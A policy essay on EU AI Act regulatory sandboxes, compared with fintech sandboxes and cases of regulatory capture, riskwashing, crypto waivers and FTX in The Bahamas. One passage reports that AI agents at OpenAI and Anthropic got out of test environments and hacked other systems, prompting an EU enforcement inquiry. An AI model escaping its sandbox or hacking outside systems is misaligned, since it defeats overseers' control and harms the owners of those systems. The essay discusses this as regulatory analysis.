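Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up AI sandboxes. Six days before that deadline, on 27 July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and gave them an extra year (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the preamble to the package, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, technical standards and national authorities were both late. The package also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which makes help with those rules less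 urgent.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules for running the sandboxes on 10 November 2026, as Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. It had published a draft in December 2025, but countries trying to meet the first deadline had to plan without a final text. The preamble, which the Norwegian legal database Europalov reproduces in *KI-forordningen* (2026), encourages states to share sandboxes and to run pilots before they formally appoint their AI authorities.

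The Commission's AI Office may also open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, mainly those that companies build on their own general-purpose models. If it does, a frontier developer that wants guidance on its chatbot will have little reason to ask a small state. National sandboxes would then deal mostly with companies that build on other companies' models.

### From the plan to the exit report

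Any provider can apply, alone or with an organisation that will use the system, such as a hospital. Under Article 58 of the Act, the authority must decide on an application within three months, and small firms take part for free unless the project causes exceptional costs. According to the preamble to the November rules, public bodies, such as a benefits agency developing its own system, should get the same terms, while larger companies may have to pay what the service costs.

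When choosing projects, the authority considers which legal questions each one raises, how much others in the sector could learn from it, how it benefits the public and how new the system is. The EU's definition of novelty is more useful for safety than the FCA's, because a system can qualify through better safety performance or a new way of protecting people's rights. The authority can also limit the number of projects to what its staff can handle. Rejected applicants can appeal, which the FCA does not allow.

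The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan covering objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. They may choose a simulation or a supervised test in real conditions, with safeguards for the people involved. The authority explains how to meet the Act's requirements and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If it finds a significant risk, the firm must reduce it. If the firm can't, the authority can stop the test and must inform the AI Office, so at least one body outside the country learns of the most serious cases.

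At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what it and the firm did, the results and the lessons. In the FCA's sandbox, the firm writes this report. The EU's arrangement should produce a more candid account because officials have no product to sell, but only if they understand the system well enough to describe its faults. They may still want the sandbox to look successful.

Few people may ever read the report. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, can see it only if the provider agrees, and it can be published only if both the provider and the authority consent. A company whose system performed badly has a reason to refuse, so reports of failures are the most likely to stay private. A policy note on sandboxes by CybeRights (2026) treats failure cases as central to what these programmes should produce.

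The Act provides a partial remedy by requiring each authority to send the AI Office and the Board an annual report on results, incidents and lessons learned, starting a year after its sandbox opens. The authority must also publish the report or an abstract online. The provider cannot veto this, but the authority must still protect confidential information.

The article doesn't require authorities to say how many people used each system or how many decisions it made, so readers may be unable to calculate an incident rate. An authority that publishes only an abstract could also leave the incidents out. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first report won't be due until August 2028.

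Article 57 lists five objectives for the sandboxes: legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, regulatory learning, and faster access to the EU market. Safety isn't on the list, but it is still part of the authorities' daily work because they must look for risks.

### Much less relief than in fintech

The FCA can choose among several kinds of relief, but the AI Act offers participants little more than protection from administrative fines, and only if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

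The protection covers fines under the AI Act. It extends to another law only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the test and gave guidance. For example, a lender that breaches consumer law while testing a credit model could still be fined if no consumer authority took part.

Besides any fine, the provider remains liable for damage the test causes to other people. Ahern, in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, finds the Act unclear on whether its own requirements apply during a test. She thinks the better reading is that they do, so a participant could avoid a fine and still be found in breach. She suggests that participants could have to carry insurance against harm to third parties, as Britain's law on automated vehicles requires.

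| | FCA sandbox | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Relief during the test | Restricted licence, waiver of FCA rules or promise not to enforce | No administrative fines if the firm follows the plan and guidance |
| Damage to users | Firm can still face claims | Firm can still face claims |
| Author of the exit report | The firm | The authority |
| Result for a successful firm | May get a full licence | Gets a report that assessors must consider favourably |
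| Rejected applicants | No appeal | Right of appeal |
| Public account | FCA's own choice of summaries | Annual report or abstract |

Protection from fines is of limited use to companies in an EU sandbox, because most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems begin when a company puts the system on the market or into service, which normally happens after the sandbox. An AI company in the sandbox is mostly preparing for obligations it doesn't have yet, whereas a restricted licence let a fintech firm do something that would otherwise have been illegal.

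Article 59 makes a small exception that lets participants developing certain systems in the public interest reuse personal data collected for other purposes, on strict conditions. Ahern expects many developers to find the conditions too burdensome.

She attributes the lack of relief to the origin of the rules. Financial regulators opened sandboxes because their rules predated the products, whereas the EU wrote the AI Act for AI, and the remaining difficulty is how to apply it. The EU has been more flexible elsewhere, though the AI Act's own limits stay as they are. A Commission proposal on medicines would allow adapted rules inside a sandbox. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a non-binding recommendation on sandboxes in general, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. In December, member states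 agreed common principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Keeping the rules in force benefits safety because people affected by a test keep their legal protection and the authority sees the product under roughly the conditions it will face after launch. If the authority waived the requirement for human oversight, for instance, a good result would be little evidence that the oversight works.

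### Why a firm might stay away

The exit report is the main benefit of taking part. National market regulators and notified bodies, the independent organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, must take it "positively into account" and speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent". The report doesn't give the firm a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume a system complies unless someone shows otherwise. According to the preamble to the November rules, leaving a sandbox is not an approval to sell.

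A provider that follows the EU's official technical standards does get that presumption, and it can then often assess its own system without a notified body. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers that large, well-resourced companies may see the sandbox as a slower way of doing the same work. Companies may also hesitate to show trade secrets to officials who deal with their competitors, or to let a regulator discover how far they are from complying. Spain tried to address the worry about trade secrets by promising permanent confidentiality, which helps attract companies but limits what outsiders can learn.

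Companies can also get help outside a sandbox. The AI Office planned a service desk to answer small firms' questions, and private companies rent out test environments. Article 60 lets providers of certain high-risk systems test them in real conditions without joining a sandbox, but Article 61 requires the informed consent of the people who take part. The tests may therefore miss the people most wary of AI, a distortion that had led the FCA to decide against a general consent rule.

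Small firms have stronger reasons to join. The standards are late, and a start-up may not be able to afford the expertise to apply them. Standards also cover technical properties such as accuracy better than fundamental rights, where a company may want an official's opinion. Some providers worry that they will miss a risk that a regulator later calls foreseeable, which is less likely if they talk to the regulator early.

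Some researchers want to make the sandbox more attractive to firms by attaching a presumption of conformity to the exit report. That would save firms from repeating work, but it would also turn a short test into something close to a safety certificate. If the EU took this route, it should at least require a minimum amount of testing.

Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's rules must ensure that taking part in one country's sandbox has the same legal effect in all the others. This gives companies in small states a better reason to join, because a start-up in Malta could use its exit report with an assessor in Germany. But the report would only help if the German assessor trusted Maltese officials, and the rule could also lead firms to look for the easiest sandbox.

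Developers also test systems in-house, and the Act may not cover those tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The exclusion became a practical question in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the case as the first test of the Act's enforcement. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing beyond the law's reach. But an agent that hacks a stranger's computer is arguably already acting in real-world conditions.

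### Spain's twelve systems

Ahern surveyed all 27 member states in mid-2025 and found only one working AI Act sandbox, in Spain. According to Marcelin's summary of the survey, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. So none of the EU's small members had a working sandbox at that point, and under the new deadline none needs one before August 2027.

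Spain invited applications between December 2024 and January 2025, received 44 and chose 12 to cover a wide range of sectors. The 12 included a credit-risk tool, facial recognition, software that checks job applications, a system that transcribes emergency calls and one that monitors patients by telephone. The data protection and medicines agencies also took part. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.

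Any company in Europe can use those guidelines, so Spain has already shared more regulatory learning than many fintech sandboxes have. But the guidelines mainly explain how to meet legal requirements. Marcelin gives no error rates for the 12 systems, such as how often the facial recognition picked the wrong person or the transcription got an address wrong.

Spain's call drew about 0.9 applications per million inhabitants. At that rate, a state of 600,000 people would receive about one application for every two calls, before rejecting any, which is a good argument for a shared sandbox.

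Some small members do have relevant experience. Ahern lists 19 EU countries with fintech sandboxes in 2024, among them Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta. The count cited earlier gave only 11 for the whole European Economic Area, so the two probably rely on different definitions of a sandbox. Luxembourg planned to give participants in its AI sandbox "an assurance of compliance" and leave certification to notified bodies. Customers may not notice the difference between assurance and certification, and a firm could use the assurance for riskwashing.

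Even countries that are well advanced have to decide what their AI sandbox is for. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre that reported on a pilot, lists testing, regulatory learning and support for innovation as the core activities, but leaves open which of them will define an AI Act sandbox.

### Guidance from Norway and Zurich

Norway's data protection authority opened an AI sandbox in 2020 that works much like the EU's, giving participants advice but no exemption from the law. Its great strength is the detailed exit report it publishes on each finished project, with more than ten published so far.

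In one early project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need help two months later. The authority concluded that the agency had a legal basis for using such predictions to support staff decisions, but was less sure that the law allowed the agency to train the model on past cases. The project identified this legal uncertainty without needing a live test. The uncertainty matters to any government that wants to build AI from its own records, and only lawmakers can resolve it.

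Another project, in which a Norwegian university examined Microsoft's Copilot assistant, came closer to producing knowledge about safety. Copilot can search everything an employee has permission to open. Many organisations give staff access to far more files than they need, and the assistant makes forgotten files easy to find. The report therefore advised organisations to correct access rights before turning Copilot on. Like the Thai bank's finding about attacks in different languages, this finding describes a condition under which a product causes harm, and others can check for that condition.

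The consultancy Agenda Kaupang evaluated the Norwegian sandbox in 2023. Such evaluations are still unusual for AI programmes. They can establish whether participants and other organisations found the advice useful, but finding out whether the systems became safer would require following them after launch.

The canton of Zurich, with about 1.6 million people, is closer in size to a small state. Its economic development office runs an AI sandbox where officials, companies and researchers work through a few cases and publish the lessons as guidance. Projects have included self-driving farm machines and software that marks pupils' work. Zurich can't waive federal law, so it offers answers to legal questions and sometimes access to public data. A small state could copy this cheaply, though the main result is again regulatory learning.

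### Tests in Britain and Utah

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 for AI that counts as a medical device. It chose five technologies for the pilot, including a Philips product that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and a tool that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will deteriorate. The regulator wanted to find gaps in its existing methods, such as how a manufacturer should prove that a language model won't invent a finding. It also used simulations to study errors without exposing patients to them. This approach suits questions about evidence, but it can't show whether a tired radiologist will catch an invented finding.

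The FCA's AI Live Testing addresses that gap by supporting firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The first group, announced in late 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The programme therefore reaches big banks, which the FCA's original sandbox mostly leaves out. Because those banks serve millions of people, any fault the FCA finds matters more.

Among these jurisdictions, only Utah's AI programme offers exemptions from the law. One of its early agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot for teenagers. Utah's AI office had chosen mental health as its first topic of study, and in March 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires such chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and restricts the sale of users' data. This is one of the clearest examples of an AI office influencing a binding rule. But the law came only a few months after the ElizaChat agreement,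 so the office's conversations with clinicians and companies probably influenced it more than test data did.

In January 2026 Utah announced a bolder pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI works alone. This is a real safety test because it sets a number in advance and compares the AI with experts. If the doctors find no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule of thumb used earlier. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be up to 1,200 dangerous ones, so the checks would need to continue, perhaps on a random sample, after the AI starts working alone.

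## How regulators become advocates for the firms they test

Utah has publicly backed Doctronic's pilot, so a dangerous prescription would embarrass the state as well as the company. That gives officials good reason to watch the pilot closely, but also to play down any problems. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. George Stigler, who won a Nobel prize in 1982 for his work on the subject, argued that any industry with enough political power will try to use the state to keep competitors out, as Knight and Mitchell recount in *The Sandbox Paradox*.

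A sandbox could lead to regulatory capture in four ways. The regulator may learn about a risk mainly from the firm that creates it, or have too much to lose if the firm fails. The regulator may also make a product look safer than the evidence justifies, or grant an exemption that it can't easily end once customers depend on the firm.

### Learning about a risk from the firm that creates it

A regulator that gets most of its information from an industry may gradually adopt the industry's view of what matters. Legal scholars such as Allen call this cognitive capture and think it more likely when the technology is complex. For example, a company testing a medical chatbot might propose to measure how often its answers match a textbook. The regulator's staff check the figures honestly and find them good, but nobody asks what happens when a frightened patient leaves out a symptom, because the company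 never raised it.

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, argue that something like this happened in Britain, with the FCA uncritically accepting the fintech industry's belief that technology can solve social problems. One early sandbox firm, for example, had an app that encouraged people with expensive debts to save small sums towards repaying them. A test can show whether these people save more, but not whether lenders should have offered them the loans. Brown and Piroska also object that financial experts designed the sandbox, while consumer groups could comment only afterwards and by invitation.

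Their evidence comes mostly from the FCA's own publications, which show how it talks about fintech but not why it talks that way. The FCA also has a mandate to promote competition, so it had a reason to welcome new products even if no firm had influenced it. Canadian securities regulators mostly spotted crypto risks that were already familiar to them, so their own habits may have misled them more than the industry did.

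British firms don't seem to join the sandbox in order to shape the rules. For *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, Fahy (2021) interviewed senior managers at 21 fintech firms, 15 of which were or had been in the sandbox. None said they wanted to influence policy in their own interest, although two wanted to help the FCA make it. In an online questionnaire, 6 of 36 respondents gave influence as a motive. Managers may not admit to such a motive, and only 52 of the more than 500 firms Fahy invited took part. Still, the answers are evidence against deliberate capture. They are little help in judging cognitive capture, which can happen without anyone intending it.

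Regulators can counter this by getting information from somebody other than the firm. Allen wants them to develop their own technical expertise and to consult independent researchers and consumer groups. Outside testers can also uncover faults. Knovel, an outside tester in Singapore, found that a simulated patient reacted the same way to kind and curt students. But the company there chooses its tester, and the tester may hope for more work from it. The results would be more independent if the regulator chose the tester.

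### Wanting the firm to succeed

When a regulator selects a firm and helps it through a test, the regulator becomes partly responsible for the firm's success. Allen, using Ahern's word, warns that the regulator can become a "cheerleader". Its staff would then have to admit that they chose badly if they reported that a product was unsafe.

Some public statements fit this description, such as Arizona's press release about one graduate and the FCA's emphasis on the money its firms had raised. But these statements don't prove that anybody hid a failure, and the FCA and MAS have both disclosed that some firms never began testing or later closed.

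The pressure is greater in a small programme. If one of 20 firms in a sandbox fails, officials can still report a 95% success rate, but if the only firm admitted in five years fails, the rate is zero and everyone knows which firm failed.

One remedy is to separate promotion from supervision. Germany's financial supervisors stayed out of sandboxes partly because they feared conflicts of interest, but still learned from talking to start-ups. In Zurich, the economic development office runs the AI sandbox but can't waive federal law, so it can't remove anyone's federal protections to help a company it favors. Norway's data protection authority has no fintech or AI industry to promote, and it published its legal doubts about the national welfare agency's project. These examples show that separation is workable and that supervisors can publish awkward findings, but not that separation reduces harm.

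Sarro suggests changing the sandbox's purpose instead. It makes little sense to have a sandbox promote innovation and ordinary regulation protect consumers if the sandbox and ordinary regulation blend into each other. A sandbox could test new ways of achieving the regulator's existing goals, including consumer protection. A government could do both by leaving promotion to another agency and judging the sandbox's staff on how well they protect people.

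### Riskwashing

Brown and Piroska define riskwashing by analogy with greenwashing. A financial regulator riskwashes when it makes a company's products seem less risky through checks that look like a real effort to find and reduce risk but are too shallow or limited to do so. They contrast this with risktaming, which reduces a risk enough to make an investment worthwhile. They accuse the FCA of presenting riskwashing as risktaming.

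The charge that regulators become advocates for the firms they test is based on how the sandbox works. A test on a few selected customers can't show what would happen to the financial system if millions used the product. Outsiders can't follow the discussions between the regulator and the firm, which makes it easy to disclose only some of the risks. And because officials help design the safeguards, they are no longer independent when they judge the result.

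The FCA's sandbox team refused to answer Brown and Piroska's detailed questions and referred them to its website, which gives some support to the complaint about secrecy. But they don't identify a product that the FCA made look safer than it was. Some of the FCA's safeguards had real effects, such as the extra capital it required from the firm that guaranteed to sell people's homes.

Brown and Piroska also say that riskwashing makes a product seem acceptable "whether it is or not", so the term could apply even to a safe product, and the accusation is hard to disprove. It is more useful to ask whether the regulator has published enough for outsiders to judge the risk. The FCA's trial of debt advice falls short by that standard, even if its unpublished error rate was low.

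Ten of the 21 managers Fahy interviewed valued admission as a way to improve their firm's reputation, and one described a place on the FCA's public list as "absolutely gold for a start-up". Some hoped that admission would reassure customers or cautious business partners, so the certification effect may extend beyond investors to people who are even less able to check a product themselves.

Many sandboxes require firms to state that the regulator doesn't endorse them, and Knight and Mitchell want every sandbox to require this. But the FCA already refuses to endorse products, and firms still want to be on its list. Published findings are a better remedy because they give customers something to judge besides the regulator's name. Norway's exit reports come closest. Brown and Piroska would also involve consumer organisations and ethics experts, and give more groups the power to block a product.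 This would make it harder for one agency to let a weak product through, but a competitor could use the same power to keep out a good one.

### A head start for the firms that get in

Knight and Mitchell worry more about harm to competitors than harm to customers. They see a paradox in the sandbox because it has to offer firms something valuable, but doing so puts the firms outside at a disadvantage. A firm with a restricted licence can build a customer base while its rival is still paying for a full one. The sandbox firm also gets free answers from the regulator, while the rival has to hire a lawyer and still can't be certain of the answer.

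This can lead to the kind of capture Stigler described. Admission is worth more if fewer firms have it, so admitted firms have a reason to lobby for limits on entry. Knight and Mitchell also worry that enforcement staff may come to see sandbox firms as the good ones and punish the same conduct more severely at other firms.

They offer these as risks to watch for, because there was little data when they wrote. Canada has since provided a partial example. In 2020, Wealthsimple, a financial technology company, became the first crypto platform in the Canadian regulators' sandbox. For a year it was the only licensed platform available to investors, according to The Logic's *Crypto has a reputation for being hostile to regulation in Canada*. Its advantage was smaller than that suggests, because unlicensed platforms kept operating without following the restrictions placed on Wealthsimple.

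To limit favouritism, Knight and Mitchell recommend broad admission, written reasons for rejection, short tests and prompt publication of what the regulator learns. Australia went furthest on admission by letting any firm that met published conditions begin without approval. In September 2020 it added formal tests of novelty and public benefit and gave the regulator 30 days to block a firm, which restored some of the regulator's discretion. Open entry treats competitors more equally, but it gives the regulator less chance to stop an unsafe product before it reaches customers.

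### Canada's temporary exemptions

The best evidence that relief from the rules can outlast a test comes from Sarro's study of Canadian crypto platforms. Broad prohibitions in Canadian securities law covered what these platforms did, so the platforms needed special permission to operate legally. In August 2020, the Canadian Securities Administrators, through which provincial regulators cooperate, announced the first such permission, for Wealthsimple.

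The relief covered some of the rules on registration, trade reporting and prospectuses, the documents that tell investors about a security before they buy it. Investment Executive, a trade publication, reported that the relief would last 24 months, or less if Wealthsimple registered with the industry's self-regulatory body sooner. The platform could offer only Bitcoin and Ether, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. becomes Canada's first registered crypto asset platform*. On paper, the test was well designed, with a narrow product, an end date and a route into ordinary regulation.

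In practice, the exit took much longer. The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions* lists further relief decisions for Wealthsimple in June 2021 and June 2023. A related company took over as a fully registered dealer on 1 January 2024, almost 17 months after the original deadline. Even then, the self-regulatory body granted it exemptions from rules on insurance and custody (how a firm holds its customers' assets).

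Those exemptions may explain why platforms couldn't start to comply when a test ended. Regulators probably wrote the insurance and custody rules for shares and bonds. The sandbox gave platforms time, but a rule that didn't suit their product at the start of a test still wouldn't suit it two years later unless somebody changed the rule or the product.

By then the platforms also had customers. The regulators could close the platforms, write general rules or keep granting individual waivers, and they mostly chose waivers. In early 2025, Sarro counted 19 platforms still operating on individual terms. The regulators didn't always enforce those terms. In 2023 and 2024 they tolerated stablecoin trading, although their public statements suggested that the terms didn't allow it.

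The regulators were stricter at other times. After several large platforms failed in 2022, they told unregistered ones to accept tougher conditions or stop operating in Canada, according to the law firm Dentons. Several left, according to *Crypto-Asset Trading Platforms React to Increased Scrutiny and New Guidance* (Bozzato and Pardoe, 2023). In August 2024 the regulators ordered platforms to register with the self-regulatory body, according to *Evolving crypto regulatory landscape* (Exner, 2025). The Ontario Securities Commission's *Crypto Businesses* lists one platform, VirgoCX, on terms that require it to wind down the part of its business that needs registration. Regulators can withdraw relief, but they tightened most sharply after a wave of failures, and Wealthsimple did not come under ordinary rules when its test period ended.

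Customers still give up some protection. Newton, another platform, relies on an exemption that regulators granted it in March 2026. Newton's *Crypto Asset Statement The Sandbox SAND*, about a token that happens to be called The Sandbox, warns that because of the exemption, customers can't use the usual statutory rights to claim damages or cancel the purchase if the statement misrepresents the token.

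It is less clear whether this amounts to capture. In the full article that Allen quotes, Sarro concludes that the regulators' efforts lend "at least some weight" to the fear that sandboxes put innovators ahead of consumers. That caution is justified, because the regulators did reduce the risk that platforms would steal or lose customers' assets. Closing 19 platforms might have pushed customers towards foreign ones with no such safeguards, so a regulator that cared only about customers might also have renewed the waivers.

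Relying on individual waivers is harder to defend more than four years after the first test began. Malaysia's central bank, by contrast, followed its sandbox tests of identity checks with draft rules for the whole industry. Canada's experience suggests that a fixed end date isn't enough. The regulator also needs to decide, before the test starts, who will write the general rule and what will happen to customers if nobody does.

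### An exemption that did end

Tokenize Xchange's exemption from licensing in Singapore came from a law, not a sandbox, so the case is not a clear counterexample, even though the regulator, MAS, ended the exemption and the company stopped operating. Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On The Ceasing Of Operations* (2025) reproduces MAS chairman Gan Kim Yong's explanation to parliament. When Singapore began to license payment and crypto services, it let existing companies, including Tokenize Xchange's operator, continue while MAS considered their applications. The operator's exemption would end as soon as MAS approved or rejected its application or the company withdrew it.

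MAS rejected the application, so the operator had to wind down its payment business in an orderly way. But the company couldn't meet its obligations to customers. On 15 August 2025 the High Court put it under interim judicial management, a form of court supervision, after several creditors petitioned. The managers estimated that it owed customers S$266.3 million. By 9 September, 2,241 customers had given the managers their details.

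An exemption with a clear end therefore did not protect the customers. MAS had disclosed on its website that the company was unlicensed, but because it didn't regulate the company, it couldn't tell parliament how many customers were affected. Gan didn't say why the company couldn't pay, so it isn't clear whether an earlier decision would have reduced customers' losses. Canada's regulators supervised how platforms held assets but found it hard to end the platforms' special treatment. A sandbox needs both supervision during the test, which MAS did not provide, and a workable exit.

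### Are small states easier to capture?

Small states are more exposed to this problem. If a regulator has only one person who understands machine learning, nobody else in the office can tell when that person has adopted a company's view. Small states also have few employers for such a specialist, so the company in the sandbox may be the official's best chance of a better job. A ban on joining supervised firms would reduce the temptation to favor the company, but it might also make the post impossible to fill.

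Small states also find it harder to separate promotion from supervision. When Gan answered for MAS, he was also the minister for trade and industry. IMDA both promotes and supervises. Larger countries combine these roles too, but they usually have other agencies, universities and consumer groups that can challenge a regulator's judgement.

But a small government can be easier to hold to account. A member of parliament had an answer from the head of MAS less than six weeks after the court order on Tokenize Xchange, although customers had already been harmed. A small regulator can also be demanding with a company it works with closely. Rwanda's central bank insisted on changes in Riha's management even though Riha was the only company in its sandbox.

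A good reputation may also discourage a regulator from lowering its standards. Fahy found that British firms wanted to join the sandbox partly because they saw the FCA as capable and procedurally correct. Admission by a regulator known for approving everyone would be worth much less to them. MAS has such a reputation to protect, and has licensed only a small share of the crypto companies that applied. This restraint is weaker in a state with a new sandbox, because the state has no reputation to lose yet and may badly want its first participant.

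### Google as partner and subject

In Singapore's AI Agents Sandbox, Google was a partner and also made the product being tested. It supplied the government with a separate agent product for officials as well. The government relied on Google for technical knowledge and had an interest in the project succeeding, and both could have affected how it described the results.

The published report describes serious privacy and security faults, so it doesn't read like an advertisement. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has its own expertise in attacks on software, which probably made it less dependent on Google's view of the risks. But the report gives no failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether its cautious optimism about agents is reasonable. That is a weakness whether or not Google influenced what the partners left out.

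The programme relaxed no law, so Canada's problem with waivers doesn't arise in the same form, but a government can still come to depend on a product. If a benefits office redesigns its forms around an agent and stops replacing the staff who used to process them, it will struggle to switch the agent off when a serious fault appears. It would be safer to agree beforehand on an error rate that would stop the project, and to choose someone independent of both Google and the purchasing office to set the tasks and count the mistakes.

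## Competition between jurisdictions and regulatory arbitrage

A state that wants to attract companies may lower its demands before any of them arrive. Companies encourage this by choosing to locate or launch where rules are weaker, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. A small state has a particular reason to weaken its rules because it receives the benefits of hosting a company, while people in other countries may bear most of the harm.

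### The incentive in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company brings its host state a benefit of 10 in jobs, taxes and fees, and that its product does expected harm of 100, spread evenly across its users everywhere. A state with 1% of the users bears harm of 1, so it gains 9 by admitting the company. A state with 20% bears harm of 20, so it would lose 10 and refuses. The world loses 90 wherever the company settles.

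A state that considers only its own residents admits the company if

$$b > s \times H$$

where *b* is the host's benefit, *s* is its share of the users and *H* is the total harm. Here the dividing line is a share of 10%. The officials in the small state could estimate the harm correctly, take no bribes and still admit the product.

The example leaves out what users gain. If the product gave them benefits worth 150, spread in the same way, both states would be right to admit it. The conflict arises only when the harm minus the users' gains is greater than the host's benefit.

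By the same arithmetic, a small state has less reason to pay for safety tests. Suppose a test costing 3 would find the fault and prevent all the harm. The state with 1% of the users would spend 3 to save 1, so it wouldn't run the test. The state with 20% would save 20. Unless other countries share the cost, a small state therefore has reason to test too little as well as to admit too much.

### Reputation, liability and laws that follow the user

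The small state might still refuse if a scandal would drive away other business. In the example, the expected damage to its reputation would have to exceed 9. If the product fails one time in ten, the damage after a failure would have to exceed 90, nine times the original benefit. A state with a large financial industry might lose that much, but one trying to start an industry has less to lose.

Liability could lead the company itself to decide against launching, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a launch has a one-in-ten chance of causing a loss of 1,000, or 100 on average. If the company had to compensate every victim in full, it would launch only if it expected to earn more than 100. If it had assets of only 200, it would pay 200 after a failure, or 20 on average, and the victims would bear the other 80.

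Other countries can also apply their own rules to any product their residents use, wherever the company is based. If countries with 80% of the users blocked the product, the harm would fall from 100 to 20, and the company would gain much less from moving. This depends on whether those countries can enforce the block.

### FTX in The Bahamas

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is a real example of a company based in a small state with customers mostly abroad, although The Bahamas licensed it rather than admitting it to a sandbox. FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Nassau in 2021 and received approval that September under the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges (DARE) Act of 2020. It collapsed in November 2022.

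When FTX's new managers published a list of potential creditors, they withheld the names of almost 9.7 million customers, according to Cayman Compass. The Bahamas has about 400,000 people, so even if all of them had held accounts, they would have made up about 4% of the customers.

A hurricane and the pandemic had just damaged tourism and offshore finance, which together supplied roughly 70% of the Bahamas' economic output. FTX brought visible benefits by hiring staff, buying property and giving to charity. In April 2022 the prime minister attended the groundbreaking for its $60 million headquarters, but Fortune (2022) reported that construction never began. The benefit was therefore smaller than it had seemed when the government embraced the company.

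People disagree about why FTX chose The Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told Blockworks that the country's "proactive stance" on cryptocurrency was a main reason, and the company also cited the absence of quarantine for arriving travellers. After the collapse, crypto executives argued that unclear American rules had pushed exchanges abroad. Duke University lecturer Lee Reiners replies in *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026) that the American rules were clear and that FTX wanted to avoid them. He adds that The Bahamas attracted FTX with a law written for crypto, a single regulator and direct access to policymakers.

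Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Reiners was opposing a crypto bill in Congress and the executives wanted new rules for their own companies. The distinction they draw also matters less than it seems, because a company can want clear rules and weak supervision at the same time, and a small state may offer both.

The Bahamian government rejects the charge of arbitrage. In the *National Address on Behalf of The Government of The Bahamas*, Pinder (2022), then attorney general, said that a company trying to avoid scrutiny could have gone to one of the many countries with no crypto rules. That is a reasonable point, but those countries couldn't have given FTX a licence to show its customers. Reiners argues that the licence made FTX look credible and that FTX's presence gave the regulator prestige.

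On paper, the DARE Act prohibited or restricted much of the conduct that ruined FTX. According to Reiners, the regulator lacked the staff and expertise to enforce it against a global group. Under the Act, the regulator also supervised only one of the group's more than 100 companies, FTX Digital Markets. It did not supervise Alameda Research, the trading firm that received billions of dollars from FTX. A comparison of different countries' laws could still have rated the Act highly, and Pinder noted that one firm had ranked the country's rules first in the world. A developer looking for a lenient jurisdiction might pay more attention to how many specialists the regulator employs.

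The regulator acted quickly once the trouble was public, freezing the assets of FTX Digital Markets eight days after the news site CoinDesk reported on Alameda's finances. Pinder presented this as proof that the law worked. But customers had already rushed to withdraw their money, and the warning had come from a journalist rather than from the regulator's own supervision.

None of the three restraints in the worked example prevented the loss:

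- *Reputation.* The Bahamas replaced the Act in 2024 with stricter rules on custody, disclosure and governance, but only after the collapse. Pinder had said in November 2022 that there was little sign of contagion beyond digital assets, and that Standard & Poor's still projected a stable outlook for the economy.
- *Liability.* The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried found that customers had lost $8 billion, as reported in DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*. The court also ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. American law reached the founder of a company based abroad, but too late to stop him.
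- *The user's own law.* Mainland China bans crypto trading, yet Haldane (2022), in *FTX customers in mainland China make up 8 per cent of total*, found that figure in a court filing.

The 8% figure may not be accurate, because the same filing placed 22% of customers in the Cayman Islands, while Cayman Compass found only 17 people or entities connected with the islands among some 4,100 named creditors. The filing still suggests that a national ban doesn't keep everybody away from a foreign website.

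### Stricter hosts in Lithuania and Singapore

Lithuania has licensed many electronic-money firms, which hold customers' money for payments without being banks. A licence from one country in the European Economic Area lets such a firm serve customers in the others, so most of the people at risk may live outside Lithuania. EU law sets the main requirements, which limits how far a small host like Lithuania can lower its standards, but customers elsewhere still depend on the national authority to supervise the firms. In June 2023 Lithuania's central bank revoked the licence of PayrNet, which provided payment services to fintech companies across Europe, for serious breaches of the rules.

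Singapore's record is the main evidence against a general race to the bottom. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has licensed only 37 of the nearly 300 companies that applied to provide crypto services. But the licensing rules mostly cover firms that serve people in Singapore, so MAS was protecting its own residents.

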